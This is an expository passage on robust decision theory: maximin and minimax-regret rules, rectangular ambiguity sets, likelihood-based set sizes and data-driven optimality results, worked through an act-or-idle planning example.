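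The maximin planner weighs outcomes by their probability within each model but ignores how likely each model is. Suppose the risk of acting is either 0.005 or 0.06. A planner who maximised the average return would act unless the higher risk had a probability above about 93 per cent. The maximin planner idles even if that probability is one in a million, as long as 0.06 belongs to the set. The usual answer is to leave very unlikely models out of the set, but a small change in a model's plausibility can still reverse the decision if it moves the model across the set's boundary.

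Savage's main objection was that a decision maker who follows the minimax rule may choose to ignore even extensive information. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) recounts Savage's 1954 example. The act-or-idle problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the planner thinks any risk from 0 to 1 is possible, and someone offers it a free report on 82 trials of an identical machine. The planner considers acting if the report contains no failures and idling otherwise.

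If the risk is about 0.063, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the report contains no failures and the planner wrongly acts on it. This lowers the plan's worst-case return from 10 to about 9.996. Idling regardless of the report guarantees exactly 10, so the maximin planner ignores the report. A longer report would not help, because any finite number of safe trials can occur by luck. If the true risk is 0.005, the planner gives up an average gain of 5.5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.004.

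Savage proposed minimax regret instead, which avoids the problem here by choosing to use the report. Using the report has a largest regret of about 4.0, compared with 9 for acting at once and 10 for idling. But Sadler notes that Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret can have the same flaw. Under either rule, the problem arises when the planner fixes the set before the evidence arrives and then commits to a complete plan.

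### Revising the set without reversing the plan

A planner could instead revise the set when evidence arrives, for example by applying Bayes's rule to each distribution in it. This can lead the planner to abandon its earlier plan even when nothing unexpected has happened.

Another of Ellsberg's urns shows this. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in an unknown ratio. A bet on "yellow or black" wins with probability 2/3, so it is worth $67. A bet on "red or black" wins with probability at least 1/3, so it could be worth as little as $33, and the maximin planner picks "yellow or black". Now suppose the planner learns that the ball is not black, which leaves a choice between yellow and red. The chance of yellow is then between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, so the planner wants to switch to red. The planner could have foreseen this before the draw, because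 both bets win if the ball is black.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified the condition that prevents such reversals, which they called rectangularity. The set must contain every combination of a possible probability for the next piece of news and a possible set of probabilities after it. This condition corresponds to the rectangularity that lets a robust planner work backwards.

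In the urn example, the planner must combine any chance of black from 0 to 2/3 with any later chance of red from 1/3 to 1. The overall chance of red then runs from 1/9 to 1, although the planner knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The guarantee for "yellow or black" falls from $67 to $0, so the planner prefers "red or black" from the start. It no longer reverses its plan, but only because it has discarded what it knew about the share of red balls. In the earlier coin-tossing example, letting the model change at every visit instead of staying fixed also lowered the guarantee, from 4.29 to 2.37.

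A controller that carries out a stored policy never revises it, so it can avoid both the reversal and the larger set. Its designer has to accept that the policy may later look wrong by the designer's own rule, and that a plan chosen at the start may ignore useful reports.

Rectangularity also doesn't shrink the set. If each model in the act-or-idle problem is a fixed risk, applying Bayes's rule to each one leaves them all in the set after any number of safe trials. To learn from the trials, the planner has to choose a threshold for fit and discard the risks that fall below it.

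### Why likelihoods don't provide a boundary

The planner can use a record to compare how well each model predicts it. After 82 safe trials, the likelihood of a risk e is (1 − e)⁸², which falls smoothly from 1 at e = 0, so no point on the curve marks where the set should end. The table gives the result of discarding every risk whose likelihood, relative to that of the best-fitting risk, is below some cut-off. With no failures in the record, each cut-off gives the same limit as an exact one-sided confidence bound for acting alone.

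| Lowest relative likelihood kept | Matching confidence level | Largest risk in the set | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 80% | 0.019 | act |
| 1/20 | 95% | 0.036 | act |
| 1/100 | 99% | 0.055 | idle |
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | 0.081 | idle |

The planner needs something else to choose a row, such as a confidence level, a prior, a required return or a ratio of losses. If the risk is either 0.005 or 0.08, idling wrongly loses 8.3 and acting wrongly loses 2.1, so the planner should act unless the evidence favours the higher risk by more than 4 to 1. This figure assumes that the two risks were equally likely beforehand. Detection-error probabilities also need a threshold.

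The choice of confidence level matters less as data accumulate. After 1,000 safe trials, even a relative-likelihood cut-off of 1/1,000 gives an upper limit on the risk of 0.007, and the planner would idle only if its ambiguity set included risks with a relative likelihood below one in 10²³. People who disagree about the right confidence level will then agree about what to do, even though the evidence still doesn't determine that level.

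Misspecification is harder to deal with. Suppose a machine's risk was 0.005 throughout the records. It might stay there, or a new supplier's parts might raise it to 0.08. The existing records are equally probable under both futures, so no amount of such data can favour one over the other. A radius based on sampling error shrinks towards zero as records accumulate, even though the risk could still rise to 0.08.

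Data can sometimes reveal misspecification. A wrong formula can produce an empty set, and risks that differ between early and late records suggest that the model isn't constant. A planner with records of 50 earlier changes of supplier could also measure how much the risk usually moved, and set the radius from that. This is evidence about future change, but it helps only if the next change resembles the earlier ones. People may find that assumption easier to accept than a radius chosen directly, but the data still can't confirm it. Evidence alone therefore can't justify a radius, although it can show that many radii are unreasonable.

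### What the optimality results settle

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the strongest mathematical reply in *From Data to Decisions* (2017). They look for the best way to turn N independent observations into a decision and an estimate of its return, without starting from an ambiguity set. Stated for a planner who wants high returns, they require the probability that the decision's true average return is lower than the estimate to fall at least as fast as e^(−rN) as N grows. Among the methods that achieve this, they look for the least cautious estimates.

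They prove that there is one optimal method, which is to maximise the worst-case return over the distributions p that satisfy

Σ q(s′) log( q(s′)/p(s′) ) ≤ r,

where q is the observed distribution. The proof uses Sanov's theorem, which gives the rate at which a misleading sample becomes less likely as the sample grows. The radius equals the required rate r, and the set does not serve as a confidence region for the true distribution.

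The result determines the size of the set, the use of relative entropy as the distance, and the order of its arguments. This order, called Burg entropy, allows outcomes that have never occurred. *From Data to Decisions* adds that chi-square sets with suitable radii are also optimal in an earlier, weaker sense.

The planner still has to choose r, and a fixed rate is an unusual goal. For an action with only safe trials, the set contains every risk up to 1 − e^(−r). With r = 0.06 this limit is 0.058, so the act-or-idle planner idles even after a million safe trials. In return, the probability of disappointment after 1,000 trials is about 10⁻²⁶, far lower than anyone needs. A planner who wants to keep that probability at 5 per cent could set r to 3.0/N, which gives the exact binomial limit for a safe record. But the theorem holds r fixed, so it does not prove that this choice is optimal.

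The theorem also assumes that the observations come from the distribution that matters for the decision. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) relaxes this assumption for data from several similar but different sources. It allows the distributions behind the data to vary within a set of size R and replaces relative entropy with a robust version. This gives some protection against misspecification, but R is another radius to choose.

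In a second group of results, the set is sized so that a lower bound on the best attainable return holds with the intended probability. For a single decision, the chi-square radius of about 2.7/N derived earlier gives a lower bound that holds 95 per cent of the time in large samples, however many outcomes there are. This remains true after the planner has picked the best decision, if one decision is clearly best. When several are nearly tied, the bound holds less often because of the optimizer's curse.

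These results give the radius for a given confidence level, but no way to choose that level. The radius is 1.6/N at 90 per cent and 5.4/N at 99 per cent. In the bus-engine simulations, the best levels were far below 95 per cent.

### From one decision to many

Both kinds of result assume a single decision and independent samples. A planner who chooses a whole policy once can treat it as a single decision, so part of the reasoning carries over, but the shape of the ambiguity set makes the rest difficult to apply.

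Suppose again that each of ten stages has an estimated success rate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.02, from 225 trials per stage. Under the large-deviation argument, the limit applies to the total relative entropy over all the trials, because misleading records at all ten stages are much less likely than a misleading record at one. If this limit is 3.0, which matches a disappointment probability of roughly 5 per cent, the worst case is a success rate of 0.884 at every stage, which gives a 0.29 chance of completing the task.

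This set is coupled, since a large error at one stage uses up the allowance for the others. The backward calculation that makes robust planning tractable generally doesn't work with such a set. The smallest rectangular set that contains it lets every stage use the whole allowance at once. Each success rate can then fall to 0.844, and the bound drops from 0.29 to 0.18. The bound is still valid, but it is no longer the least cautious one, which the theorem was meant to provide.

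The coverage results have the same problem. A chi-square radius of 2.7/225 at every stage lowers each success rate by 0.033 and gives a bound of 0.24, whereas the correct 95 per cent bound, calculated earlier, is 0.31. A tenth of that radius at each stage would give the correct bound, but this factor of ten works because there are ten equally important stages. In a general Markov decision process, the right correction depends on how often the policy visits each state and how much the next state's value varies there. The policy also depends on the radius, so no single radius gives correct coverage for every problem.

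### Stating the judgement openly

Someone might answer that it is unreasonable to demand a set based on evidence alone, since a Bayesian also has to choose a prior and a classical statistician an error rate. On this view, a principled method can offer only a clear statement of the judgement, in terms others can dispute, and a correct calculation of what it implies.

This reply answers the charge that robust planning is uniquely arbitrary, but it doesn't make every openly stated radius a good one. A planner who states a 95 per cent confidence level is following a convention, and may not have considered whether the next year will resemble the last.

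Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem can help because it connects the set to simple choices. An engineer could compare acting on a new machine, whose risk is unknown, with acting on machines whose risks are known. If the engineer is indifferent when the known risk is 0.04, the set runs up to 0.04 and the planner should act. The axioms also imply that changing the rewards should not change the engineer's answer, as long as a higher risk still makes acting worse. If the answer does change, no single set describes the engineer's preferences, and the planner has no stable judgement to use.

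When several people share a decision, the set can represent the range of their opinions. In 1951 Savage defended a version of Wald's rule for such groups, as a compromise that keeps the largest sacrifice by any member small. His version minimised regret, so it can lead to a different decision from maximin. Suppose one engineer believes the risk is 0.005 and another believes it is 0.08. By the first engineer's estimate, idling is 8.3 worse than acting, and by the second's, acting is 2.1 worse than idling. Under Savage's rule they would therefore act, while under maximin they would idle. With either rule, someone has to decide whose opinions count, because adding a third engineer who believes that failure is certain would raise the largest sacrifice from acting to 9, above the 8.3 from idling.
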